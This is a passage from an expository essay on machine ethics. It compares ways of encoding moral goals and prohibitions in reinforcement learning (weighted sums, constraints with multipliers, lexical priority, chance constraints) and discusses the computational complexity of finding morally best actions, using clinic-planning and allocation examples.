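Another formula converts each goal into a utility and scores each option by its lowest utility. If the utilities are the benefits in the table, this is maximin, and it selects R. Suppose instead that A already gets 5 points from an existing hospital and B gets none, and that utility measures the gain over the present. P then gives A and B gains of 5 and 1, Q gives 3 and 3, and R gives 1 and 6, so the rule selects Q. Using the minimum can therefore select a compromise that no weights would, but the choice still depends on how the designer scales the goals against each other.

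With non-linear formulas, the best action may depend on what has already accumulated. Imagine a mobile clinic that spends each weekday in one of two districts, A or B. A day in A adds 4 points to A's total, and a day in B adds 3 to B's. The value of the week is A's total if B has at least 3 points by the end, and 0 otherwise. If the clinic spends Monday to Thursday in A, it should go to B on Friday, because this raises the value of the week from 0 to 16. If it spends Monday in B and the next three days in A, it should go to A on Friday, which raises the value from 12 to 16. The best choice differs even if conditions in the districts are the same on both Fridays. Under a weighted sum, the points already collected add the same amount to both options, so they could not affect Friday's choice.

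This is a problem for standard learning methods that use dynamic programming. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that weighted sums have limitations, and say they are widely used because they preserve the Bellman equation, on which dynamic programming relies.

Singh and colleagues avoid the problem by showing the agent its running totals and rewarding each step with the change in u that it causes. In the example, going to B on Friday would give a reward of 16 in the first week and nothing in the second. Without discounting, the rewards for all the steps add up exactly to the value of the whole week. The running totals are a form of the memory discussed earlier and have the same drawback. In tests in a survival game, agents trained this way kept to a limit on harmful acts more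 reliably than agents trained on weighted sums.

### Calculating the weights

Other researchers keep the weighted sum and try to calculate suitable weights. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, want an agent that puts ethics first and then does its own task as well as it can. In their example, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another agent, or take it to a bin, which is slower. The agent earns 20 points for being at its destination and loses 1 for each step it spends anywhere else. On a separate ethical scale, it loses 1 point for hitting the other agent and earns 1 for using the bin.

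Their algorithm first computes the policies that are best under at least one set of weights. With the weight on the task fixed at 1, there are three:

| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Best when the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Comply with the rule against hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Take the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

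The algorithm then takes the two policies with the highest ethical values and finds the weight at which they tie. Here 1.43 + 0.12w = 0.59 + 0.24w, which gives w = 7. With a weight of 7.1, an ordinary learning algorithm learned to use the bin.

They also prove that a suitable weight exists in any finite environment where fully ethical behaviour is possible, just as a large enough weight reproduced lexical priority among the three clinic plans. This is compatible with the proof about Q, because a policy that comes first on one goal is always on the outer side of the hull, as R is for district B. The method therefore suits a designer who already knows which goal has priority, but not one who wants a compromise behind the edge. The weight of 7 does not measure how important civility is, because it depends on the scale of the task rewards. If the designer multiplied all of those rewards by ten,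 the weight would also have to be ten times as large to produce the same behaviour.

The 2023 paper extends the method to several ranked values, including the agent's own task, "achievement", which might not rank first. In one example, four actions are rewarded on three values: (5, 4, −1), (1, −2, 8), (4, 3, 8) and (5, 3, 2). The third value has priority, then the first, then the second. The third action should win because it ties with the second action for the best score on the third value and beats it on the first. Weights of 10, 1 and 100 produce this result, but so do 3, 1 and 4. The algorithm looks for small weights because its designers assume that providing rewards uses resources. It handled up to seven goals and almost a million situations in under five hours, but the computation required grew exponentially with the number of values.

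Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, apply the approach to a simulated autonomous vehicle, whose behaviour changes with the order of three values: safety, achievement and comfort. As *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) points out, this series of papers assumes that the values are totally ordered. Many moral conflicts are hard because people disagree about that order.

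An independent test shows that the calculated weight also depends on the training set-up. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* applied the method to a simulated agent that had its own task as well as duties not to push people and to rescue anyone who fell into the water. When every episode began in the same situation, the calculated ethical weight was 0.53. With random starting situations, the agent trained with a weight of 3.45. A weight large enough for one starting point may be too small for another, so a designer needs to know which situations the machine will face in use.

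### Learning the weights or leaving them open

Designers can also infer weights from people. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) use people's preferences to learn the different value systems in a society. Weights can also change during use. In *Dynamic value alignment through preference aggregation of multiple objectives*, Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023) let drivers' changing preferences guide the traffic lights at a simplified intersection, and report better overall results on speeds, stops and waits. With both approaches, designers don't have to guess what people care about. But if the system still maximises a weighted sum, it will not choose an option like Q, even with perfectly accurate weights.

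Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, accept that defining a function that combines several values correctly is difficult. They propose computing all the Pareto-optimal protocols and letting the organisation's decision-makers pick one, and they use firefighters as an example. In the clinic example, the planners would see P, Q and R side by side and could choose Q without stating any weights. With many goals, the list may be too long for anyone to read, and a machine that must act within a second cannot wait for people to choose.

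An economic argument also supports applying priorities late. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares systems trained to make accurate predictions with systems whose training already weights some errors more heavily than others. Under certain conditions, the second kind learns less about distinctions that matter little under those weights. A later user with different priorities cannot recover that information by changing the weights, because the system never learned it. However, Gans finds that building the priorities into training can be better when people find it too hard to turn accurate predictions into good decisions themselves.

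## Should a moral prohibition be a penalty, a constraint or an absolute priority?

Many people think of "do not lie" as a prohibition and do not expect to weigh it against profit or convenience each time. A designer can give a machine such a prohibition as a penalty, a constraint or an absolute priority. A penalty subtracts an amount from the objective for every lie. A constraint limits how much the machine may lie, and the machine maximises its objective within that limit. With an absolute (lexical) priority, the machine considers its other goals only to break ties between options that do equally well at avoiding lies. A penalty is a soft rule in Greene and colleagues' sense, because good enough consequences can override it, whereas their hard rules are unconditional.

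### Putting a price on lying

Suppose a program that sells used cars earns one point for each pound of profit and loses 1,000 points for each lie. It will lie about a car's accident record if the lie brings in an extra £1,500, because it gains 500 points overall, but it will tell the truth if the lie would bring in only £900. If the penalty is raised to 10,000 points, the program will still lie whenever a lie brings in more than £10,000. This is the right behaviour if a large enough good can justify a lie and the penalty matches the harm the lie does, but not if no profit justifies lying to a customer.

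An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how much the size of the penalty matters. In a computer game, an agent had to find food and survive, and it could kill harmless animals for food. Each kill was worth about 2.5 points. With a penalty of 10 points per kill, agents killed an animal in about 1 per cent of episodes. With a penalty of only 1 point, they killed two or more animals in 13.8 per cent.

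In a game, the designer can measure how much a program gains from a violation, but nobody knows the largest gain that lying will ever offer a sales program. A designer may therefore set an enormous penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1,000,000 points and any answer to a customer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a lie by the program's definition. Each answer then has an expected penalty of 100 points, so if an answer earns 50 points on average, the program does best by never answering anyone.

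The same penalty also makes learning harder. A program that has given 1,000 answers has about a 90 per cent chance of having told no lies, in which case it estimates the average penalty per answer at zero. If it has told one lie, it estimates the average at 1,000 points, ten times the true figure. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes both kinds of failure in safe reinforcement learning. It says that penalty methods need careful tuning and often large penalties, and that without such tuning they produce either overly cautious policies or persistent violations.

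A designer can also punish a violation by ending the episode, so the agent loses any reward it could still have earned. Singh and colleagues tried one version that ended the episode at the first violation and another that ended it at the fourth. The punishment is smaller when the agent is about to finish, because it has little reward left to earn.

### Constraints and the multiplier method

With a constraint, the designer states how many violations are acceptable and does not have to price them. Researchers usually write this as a constrained Markov decision process, in which every step has a cost as well as a reward. The problem is to find the policy π that solves

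maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected return (the total reward), J_c(π) is the expected total cost and d is the limit. If a lie has a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, then J_c(π) is the expected number of lies in an episode.

Most learning algorithms improve a single number, so they need a way to combine return and cost. They use a multiplier, written λ, which is a price per unit of cost that the algorithm adjusts as it learns:

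1. Start with λ at zero or some other low value.
2. Let the machine act for a number of episodes and record the average cost, Ĉ.
3. Change the policy so as to increase the return minus λ times the cost.
4. Replace λ with λ + η(Ĉ − d), or with zero if that is negative. The step size η controls how quickly the price changes.
5. Go back to step 2 and continue until the policy and the price settle.

Suppose the sales program is allowed an average of one lie a day, λ is 200 and η is 50. If it averages three lies a day, λ rises to 200 + 50 × (3 − 1) = 300. If it then averages 0.4 lies a day, λ falls to 300 + 50 × (0.4 − 1) = 270.

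A penalty is therefore a fixed multiplier. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) make this point about training systems to withstand disturbances in their input, where designers usually add a robustness term with a fixed weight. A designer who penalises lying sets its weight and accepts however many lies result, whereas under a constraint the algorithm adjusts the weight to meet the designer's limit on lies.

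The multiplier, which sets the size of the penalty, rises only after the machine has exceeded the limit. Belouadah and colleagues say the machine therefore behaves unsafely while the multiplier is small, becomes too cautious once it is large, and swings between the two. Their method adds a correction that applies only while the policy is over the limit. To avoid overshooting, the correction takes smaller steps where a slight change of policy has a large effect on the quantity being limited. They report that in simulated navigation and movement tasks, the method returned to the limit faster than competing methods and kept more of the reward. The delay in raising the multiplier matters morally if the machine learns on the job, because it will lie to real customers while the multiplier is still too low.

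### A minimum for district B

In the clinic example, suppose the planner must maximise total welfare subject to a mean benefit of at least 3 for district B. The solution is Q, because P gives B too little and R has a lower total.

The multiplier method cannot find this solution. It scores each plan by its total welfare plus λ × (B's mean − 3).

| Plan | Total welfare | B's mean | Score with multiplier λ |
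|---|---|---|---|
| P | 820 | 1 | 820 − 2λ |
| Q | 700 | 3 | 700 |
| R | 600 | 6 | 600 + 3λ |

Q scores at least as well as P only if λ is at least 60, and at least as well as R only if λ is at most 33.3. No λ satisfies both conditions, because a multiplier turns the problem back into a weighted sum, and Q lies behind the edge that joins P and R.

Suppose the algorithm starts with λ = 0 and η = 1 and uses the top-scoring plan in every round. It starts with P, which leaves B 2 points short, so λ rises by 2 each round. At λ = 44, P and R both score 732. Above 44 the algorithm switches to R, which gives B 3 points more than the limit, so λ falls by 3 and the algorithm soon returns to P. From then on it uses P in three rounds for every two of R. The clinic service gets whichever plan is in use when the designer stops the training.

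These proportions correspond to a lottery with a 0.6 chance of P and a 0.4 chance of R. B's expected mean benefit is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3, exactly the limit, and expected total welfare is 0.6 × 820 + 0.4 × 600 = 732. If the planner may use lotteries and the limit applies to the average, this lottery is the best solution, beating Q by 32 points. But there is a 60 per cent chance that B gets a benefit of 1, which is too little for a doctor on call at night.

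A planner with three plans can avoid multipliers by crossing out the plans that break the limit and choosing the best of the rest. A learning system has too many possible policies to list, so designers use multipliers despite this weakness.

### Limits on the average and limits in every episode

The lottery meets the limit because the constraint J_c(π) ≤ d applies to an average. The earlier comparison between Q and a coin toss turned on the same choice. In symbols, with G for the totals of one episode (such as its return and its number of violations), u for the formula that rates them and E for the average over episodes, the two options are:

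rating the average: u(E[G])

averaging the ratings: E[u(G)]

Under the first formula, good episodes can make up for bad ones. Nine days without a lie and one day with ten lies average one lie a day, the same as telling one lie every day. Under the second formula, u can treat the day with ten lies as a serious failure.

In a preprint from August 2026, Singh and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. Their survival game, Craftax, presented three dilemmas in which breaking a rule could help the agent score:

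- No Killing forbids killing cows, bats and snails, which are easy food. An agent can grow plants to eat instead.
- Sustainability allows the agent to cut eight units of wood per episode and counts each further unit as a violation.
- Proportional Force forbids killing a hostile creature that is more than five squares away.

They compared four training methods: fixed penalties, weighted sums with five different weights, multipliers with four different limits on the average, and a utility that applies to each episode separately. Including control experiments, they trained agents in 183 runs of a billion steps each. The per-episode utility has roughly this form:

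u = gate × return − charge × violations

The gate is close to 1 while the number of violations is within the episode's allowance, and close to 0 beyond it. One violation over the allowance therefore removes nearly all credit for the episode's return, and no other episode can make up for the loss.

In No Killing, the four methods produced about the same mean return for a given mean number of violations. An agent without any rule earned a return of 37.1 and killed an animal in 95 per cent of episodes, while the strictest agents of every kind earned about 31 or 32. Singh and colleagues expected the methods to look similar on these measures, because two agents can have identical averages and still distribute their violations very differently.

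The differences appeared when they looked at single episodes. They compared three No Killing agents with similar returns over roughly 2,400 episodes each:

| Training method | Mean return | Episodes with more than one kill | Mean kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode utility, allowance of one kill | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Multiplier, average limit of 0.5 kills | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
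| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The advantage of the agent with the per-episode utility seems to come from its objective. The agent also received running totals for return and violations, but when Singh and colleagues gave weighted-sum agents the same information, their worst episodes hardly improved. In Sustainability, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations with the per-episode utility and 3.73 with the multiplier.

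The figure of 2.20 makes the weighted sum look worse than it is. Singh and colleagues call the comparison generous to the weighted-sum agent because its return was higher, but an agent can earn a higher return by killing more animals. The weighted-sum agent also committed violations at nearly twice the overall rate of the other two, which would make its worst episodes worse under any method. The comparison with the multiplier agent is closer, and the gap there is only 0.10, with reported margins of 0.07 and 0.03. The per-episode agent was allowed one kill in every episode, while the multiplier agent was limited to half a kill on average. The multiplier agent was never trained to stay below two kills in each episode, so its occasional excess is unsurprising. The more useful finding is that the per-episode limit reduced return very little. Compared with the agent without a rule, the per-episode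 agent lost 2.9 points of return and the multiplier agent 2.7.

All the results come from one game, with three training runs per setting. One run in Sustainability collapsed. Proportional Force provided no real test, because even agents without the rule almost never broke it. The per-episode agent could still exceed its allowance, because the game and the agent's choices were both partly random.

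Singh and colleagues also trained agents on a utility that a network had learned from ranked episodes. In Proportional Force, none of these episodes contained more than one violation. For high-scoring episodes, the learned utility was −21.9 with three violations and −26.2 with one, so the worse conduct ranked higher. Learning a prohibition from data requires examples of people or machines breaking it.

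Singh and colleagues recommend per-episode limits only in some cases. Such a limit makes sense when a later good deed does not undo the harm, as with killing or deception. A limit on the average is simpler for something like an electricity budget, where a system can use more today and less tomorrow.

The same issue arises with language models. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains a reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harmfulness. It then trains a language model to maximise expected reward, using a multiplier to keep the expected cost within a limit. Because the limit applies to the average over many prompts, very harmless answers to some users can offset a dangerous answer to another.

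### Absolute priority when outcomes are uncertain

A person who thinks no benefit can justify a violation may want to give it an infinite penalty. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, shows why this fails. In his example, a patient will die without treatment, and a doctor can choose among three medicines that all cure the disease. The first has a 0.2 chance of causing a fatal reaction, the second 0.01 and the third 0.00000001. The doctor should clearly give the third. But infinity times any positive probability is infinity, so all three medicines have an expected utility of minus infinity and are ranked as equally bad.

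Finite numbers do not work either. Smith considers a scale on which one person's headache counts as −1, two people's as −1.5, three people's as −1.75 and so on. If a death counts as −2, no number of headaches is as bad. But the second person's headache then counts half as much as the first person's, which Smith regards as a significant drawback. The priority also disappears under risk, because a 40 per cent chance of death counts as −0.8, so a machine would accept it to spare one person a headache.

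Utilities written as lists avoid the problem with the medicines. The machine first compares the chance of death and considers headaches only if the chances are equal, so it chooses the third medicine. But two actions almost never have exactly the same chance of violating a prohibition, so the machine will always take the action with the lowest chance, and its other goals will hardly ever affect its choice.

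An absolute prohibition is hard to apply when we do not know whether an act would violate it, which philosophers discuss as the problem of risk. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, present a case in which a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. We can save them only by shooting the skier, and we do not know whether he is acting on purpose. A theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent needs a rule for how sure we must be of his guilt before we shoot. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues against three possible answers for theories of this kind.

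An absolute prohibition on any action that has some chance of being a violation would forbid almost everything. Huemer points out that anything a person does might break a promise they have forgotten making, so an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid every action. A prohibition only on actions that are certain to be violations would almost never apply, because hardly anything is certain.

The remaining answer is to set a threshold, such as forbidding the shot if the chance that the skier is innocent is above 5 per cent. Suppose there are two skiers on two slopes, each threatening ten people, and each has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. If the chances are independent, we may shoot either one, whether or not we shoot the other. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84 per cent, so we may not shoot both.

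Absolute duties to bring something about lead to the reverse paradox. In Huemer's example, a donor believes that producing an artistic masterpiece matters more than any amount of poverty relief, provided the chance of success is above a threshold. Two artists need $10,000 each, and each has a chance of success just below the threshold. The donor should support neither artist if he considers the gifts separately, but both if he considers them together.

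*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) replies that a moral constraint protects individual people. Each skier has a claim not to be shot that depends on the chance of his own innocence. "At least one of the two skiers" is not a further person with a claim of his own, so if we may shoot each, we may shoot both. This reply removes the paradox, but it is less convincing when many people are involved. Huemer applies an absolute ban on knowingly punishing the innocent to criminal courts. If courts convict 1,000 people who each have a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, they can expect to punish about 40 innocent people. Aboodi and colleagues can say that the courts respected each person's claim. However, someone who designs such a system knows in advance that it will punish innocent people, and someone who designs a machine to make one kind of decision thousands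 of times is in a similar position.

Another reply is to prohibit only intended harm, on the assumption that agents can be certain of their own intentions. Huemer doubts this because intentions may be unconscious. The restriction also doesn't resolve cases where we intend to harm someone who may be innocent, as with the skier.

Martin Smith's solution is to ignore some risks altogether, chosen by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how improbable it is. A particular lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but a win would not be abnormal. Small probabilities add up when we combine them, which caused the trouble with the two skiers, whereas a collection of abnormal events does not become normal just because it is large. This solution is hard for a designer to implement because a machine can estimate probabilities from data but would need some other basis for judging what is abnormal.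 *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, a later article by Smith, replies to three objections by Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson.

Ignoring improbable outcomes is also difficult because the result can depend on how one divides up the possibilities, a problem Barrington (2022) discusses in *Deontological decision theory*. If a machine ignores all outcomes with a chance below 1 in 1,000, it must still consider "the patient dies this week" when the chance is 1 in 500. But if a programmer lists death on each day of the week as a separate outcome, all seven may fall below 1 in 1,000, and the machine would then ignore the risk.

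### Prohibitions with a stated probability

Engineers who build prohibitions into machines often use a threshold. Greene and colleagues proposed in 2016 treating a machine's ethical laws as "chance constraints", which set an upper bound on the risk of breaking them.

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) combines such a threshold with a logical formula. The reward describes the machine's task, and the formula describes a norm, such as "with probability at least 0.85, avoid the hazard until you reach the goal". In one example, a care robot saves time by changing the order of a person's shower, breakfast and medicine, although people expect a certain order. A formula can state that order directly, but a designer would find it hard to express through rewards.

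Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the formula. In each situation, it calculates the probability of satisfying the formula after each available action and discards those with a probability below the threshold. It then switches to the remaining action with the highest expected return if that action improves on the current one. It repeats these steps for all situations until the policy stops changing.

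Makarova and Abbas prove that the final policy satisfies the formula and that no permissible change in a single situation would improve it. A better policy may still exist that differs in two or more situations. This happened in their tests, even though the problems had only four and six situations. Adding random exploration helped, but on the harder formula for the larger problem, at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

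The threshold here applies to a whole run of the machine. If two risky steps in one run each have a 4 per cent chance of violating the norm, the algorithm counts the combined risk, so splitting a forbidden action into two permissible ones does not make it permissible. The paradox returns if the machine performs many runs, or if many copies of it are in use, because each run has its own 15 per cent allowance for hitting the hazard. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that such a number can seem arbitrary, but answer that engineers often derive it from the failure rates of components and from a wider study of what is acceptable. That is a sensible way to set a limit on collisions, but failure rates cannot be used to decide how often a machine may lie.

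### When the limits cannot all be met

Makarova and Abbas's algorithm must start from a policy that satisfies the formula. Belouadah and colleagues assume that some policy meets the limit with room to spare. In practice, a designer may set limits that no policy can meet.

Suppose the clinic planner must give B a mean of at least 7, which no plan achieves. The multiplier rises until the planner chooses R, which leaves B 1 point short, and then keeps rising without changing the choice. A multiplier that never stops rising is therefore a useful warning that the limit may be impossible to meet. Programmers often cap the multiplier, and once it reaches the cap, the constraint becomes an ordinary penalty.

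The problem is worse when two limits conflict. Suppose district A must have at least 9 and district B at least 3. P meets only A's limit, Q and R meet only B's, and no lottery among the plans meets both. If each district has its own multiplier, the algorithm raises B's multiplier while it uses P and A's while it uses R. It alternates between these two plans as both multipliers grow, and it never selects Q, which misses A's limit by only one point.

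A system of penalties does not break down in this way, because it can always add up the violations and choose the option with the lowest total. Makarova and Abbas leave conflicts between norms for later work. Greene and colleagues propose giving the constraints priorities and adding a separate component to resolve conflicts. They also expect that strictly applying a rule will sometimes have unacceptable results, and cite Aristotle's view that a good judge needs equity, the ability to correct the law in such cases.

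In the clinic example, ranking the limits gives a clear answer. If B's limit comes first, the planner chooses Q over R because Q leaves A with the smaller shortfall. If A's limit comes first, the planner chooses P, the only option that meets it. A designer who does not want to rank the districts could minimise the total shortfall instead. In points of mean benefit, P falls short by 2, Q by 1 and R by 3, so Q is best. But if each shortfall is multiplied by the number of residents in the district, P falls short by 2 × 20 = 40, Q by 1 × 80 = 80 and R by 3 × 80 = 240, so P is best.

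## How hard is it to compute the morally best action?

So far the clinic planner has compared three plans, which a person could do on paper. A real health service can adopt any combination of many measures, such as evening hours, home visits or a minibus. With 30 optional measures, the planner has 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 packages to choose from, excluding the one that adopts nothing.

The measures affect one another, so the planner cannot just score each one separately and adopt those that do more good than harm, which would take only 30 checks. If home visits and a minibus would each help the same 40 housebound patients, adopting both helps 40 people rather than 80. Evening hours may help nobody in district B until a bus runs there. The score of a package is therefore not the sum of the scores of its parts, and the obvious way to be sure of finding the best package is to try them all.

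Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates the same count with a salad bar of 30 ingredients, some of which taste good alone and awful together. A diner who can judge one salad per second needs about 34 years to find the best one. A computer that scores a billion packages per second needs about one second for 30 measures, but its speed is soon used up:

| Measures (n) | n² | Packages (2ⁿ − 1) | Time at a billion packages per second |
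|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,023 | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 900 | 1.07 billion | 1 second |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1.13 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 60 | 3,600 | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |

The number of steps grows polynomially if it stays below some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n² or n³. It grows exponentially if each added item multiplies the number of steps, as each added measure doubles the number of packages. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method always solves it in polynomial time. This dividing line is rough, because a polynomial method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is too slow to use, and an exponential method is fast enough for a clinic with five measures and 31 packages.

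The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The question "Is there a package worth at least 700?" is in NP if the planner can quickly score any package. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such fast method exists, but nobody has proved it. Choosing the best package is NP-hard even if measures interact only in pairs, so that 30 single scores and 435 pair scores describe the whole problem.

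PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists think they are harder still. For an undecidable problem, no method gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that it is undecidable whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop.

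### Prediction, hidden facts and other agents

Stenseke examines what the main moral theories would require a machine to compute. For consequentialism, he first imagines an oracle that instantly gives the value of the outcome of any action or combination of actions, so the machine only has to compare values. This is easy for single actions and manageable for combinations of at most two, since 30 actions allow only 465 of these. If combinations can be any size, the number of oracle queries grows exponentially with the number of actions, and it grows faster still if the order of the actions matters. Four actions form 15 combinations but 64 ordered sequences. Many planning problems are PSPACE-complete, which means that they can be solved with polynomial memory and are at least as hard as every other problem that can.

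Without the oracle, the machine has to predict the outcomes itself. Stenseke's example is a network of eight yes-or-no facts about a runaway trolley, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the train operators are stressed and whether somebody pulls a lever. Arrows lead from causes to effects, and each fact has a probability that depends on its causes. Computing the probability of a collision, exactly or approximately, is NP-hard if such networks can have any shape. The calculation is easy for a chain, in which each fact depends only on the one before. Fast approximation is also possible if the network contains no probabilities close to zero. But a designer who simplifies the network may leave out a real cause, and a moral machine has to account for rare disasters, whose probabilities are close to zero.

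Machines must also act without seeing everything that matters. A care robot hears what a patient says about her pain but cannot observe the pain. For problems of this kind, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete over a limited number of steps and undecidable over an unlimited future. In another of Stenseke's examples, a kindergarten manager has fewer babysitters than children and must decide whom to watch, while the unwatched children keep changing what they do. This is a "restless bandit" problem, in which it is PSPACE-hard even to tell whether the best achievable reward is above zero. A method that always achieved at least half of the best reward would answer that question, so we cannot expect a fast method with such a guarantee.

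Other agents make the problem harder, because the machine's best action depends on theirs and theirs may depend on the machine's. For example, two hospitals might each plan their ambulance routes around the other's. Stenseke counts such strategic situations among the sources of intractability. Even in two-player games, it is NP-hard to tell whether there is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player would gain by changing alone) in which the payoffs add up to at least a given total.

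Stenseke concludes from these results, and from others on logic, learning and the meaning of rules, that perfect moral machines are impossible. This follows if "perfect" means finding the exact optimum quickly for every possible input, and if P and NP differ, as he assumes. The conclusion applies less clearly to a machine with a narrow job, which never receives most of the possible inputs. A human who tried to compute the optimum would face the same problems, so the conclusion is not a reason to leave the decisions to people. Stenseke expects AI methods to outperform humans in a range of tasks related to ethical decisions.

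### Is following rules cheaper?

Many researchers in machine ethics assume that a machine needs less computation to follow rules than to predict consequences. The results of two complexity studies appear to conflict on this point. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, compared three ways of evaluating actions and found hedonism less complex than consequentialism and deontology, which fell into equivalent complexity classes. Felix Lindner, Robert Mattmüller and Bernhard Nebel (2020) analysed the moral evaluation of action plans. According to Stenseke, they found that judging a plan by either of two forms of deontology takes time proportional to its length. Judging it by principles of harm avoidance is co-NP-complete, which means that a "no" is quick to verify but a "yes" may not be, and judging it by utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete.

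The difficulty depends on what the machine has to do, although Stenseke and Balkenius call these findings conflicting in their 2022 workshop paper, *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*. Lindner and colleagues ask whether an existing plan is permissible. If every act carries a label such as "forbidden", the machine only has to check the labels in the plan. To certify the plan as the best by a utilitarian standard, it must establish that no other sequence of acts would have a better outcome. Checking a duty can take just as much computation if the duty refers to effects. For example, acts carry no label showing whether they violate "Do not harm anyone", so the machine has to predict who would be hurt.

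As Stenseke and Balkenius describe Reynolds's result, both consequentialism and deontology take exponential time in the worst case. Looking further ahead can lead to exponential growth in the number of action sequences. One agent with 10 possible actions per step has 10³ = 1,000 sequences over three steps and 10²⁰ over 20 steps. In general, M actions per step give Mᴸ sequences over L steps. This is exponential in L but polynomial in M for a fixed L, so a single machine that looks three steps ahead can cope with many possible actions. If N agents each choose an action at every step, there are Mᴺᴸ combinations, so the count is also exponential in the number of agents.

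### Dividing six pieces of equipment

The choice of social welfare function also affects how hard the computation is. Suppose a planner must divide indivisible goods among several parties whose values are additive, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. To maximise total welfare, the planner gives each good to the party that values it most. This works because what a good adds to the total does not depend on who gets the other goods. With 1,000 goods and 50 parties, the planner has to look at 50,000 values.

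Under maximin, which ranks outcomes only by the welfare of the worst-off party, it matters who gets what. Suppose districts A and B need the same six pieces of equipment and agree that they are worth 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 points. Every division totals 10 points, so a planner who maximises total welfare can choose any of them. A maximin planner wants the district with the smaller share to get as much as possible. Giving A the pieces worth 3 and 2, and B the rest, leaves each with 5. No division can do better, because two districts that share 10 points cannot both have more than 5. Of the 64 ways to hand out the equipment, 10 achieve this.

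The partition problem is to decide whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, and Richard Karp proved in 1972 that it is NP-complete. Any method for maximin can solve it if we treat the numbers as goods, run the method for two parties with identical values, and check whether the poorer party gets exactly half. Maximin is therefore NP-hard even for two parties who agree about everything. The same is true of Nash welfare, which multiplies the parties' benefits, because the product is also largest when both get the same: 5 × 5 = 25, compared with 4 × 6 = 24. Bebchuk (2025), in *NP-Hardness of Approximating Nash Social Welfare with Supermodular Valuations*, notes that Nash welfare is known to be NP-hard in this case.

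The six pieces of equipment are easy to divide, though, and so are much longer lists of goods with similarly small values. The planner goes through the goods one at a time and records which totals district A could have. After the piece worth 3, A can have 0 or 3. After the first piece worth 2, A can have 0, 2, 3 or 5, and 5 is half of the 10 points available. The number of possible divisions doubles with each good, but the number of different totals never exceeds 11. For 1,000 goods worth at most 10 points each, it never exceeds 10,001.

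For two districts, this method becomes slow only when the values have very many digits, such as 30, and nobody measures health benefits that precisely. The NP-hardness of maximin therefore matters little in practice for two districts. With many parties, the planner must record every combination of their totals, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parties.

### Few kinds of goods

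Real services often divide many copies of a few goods, such as doses, beds and nursing shifts. Nguyen and Elbassioni (2026), in *Maximizing p-Mean Social Welfare in the High-Multiplicity Setting*, a preprint dated 6 October 2026, worked out how much this helps. They studied a family of social welfare functions with an adjustable number p:

W = ((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here u₁ to uₙ are the benefits to the n parties. Setting p to 1 gives the average, which ranks options in the same order as total welfare. As p falls, worse-off parties count for more. Nash welfare corresponds to p = 0 and maximin to p = −∞, both defined as limits of the formula.

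| Kinds of goods | Total welfare (p = 1) | Other fixed p below 1 | Nash welfare (p = 0) | Maximin (p = −∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| 2 | polynomial | NP-hard | unresolved | polynomial |
| 3 or more | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The table covers finding an exact optimum when values are additive and never negative, p is a fixed rational number (in the third column), and there can be any number of parties, whose values may all differ. The input gives the number of copies as an ordinary numeral. Writing 2,000,000 doses this way takes seven digits, so a method that handles doses one at a time needs a number of steps exponential in the length of the input.

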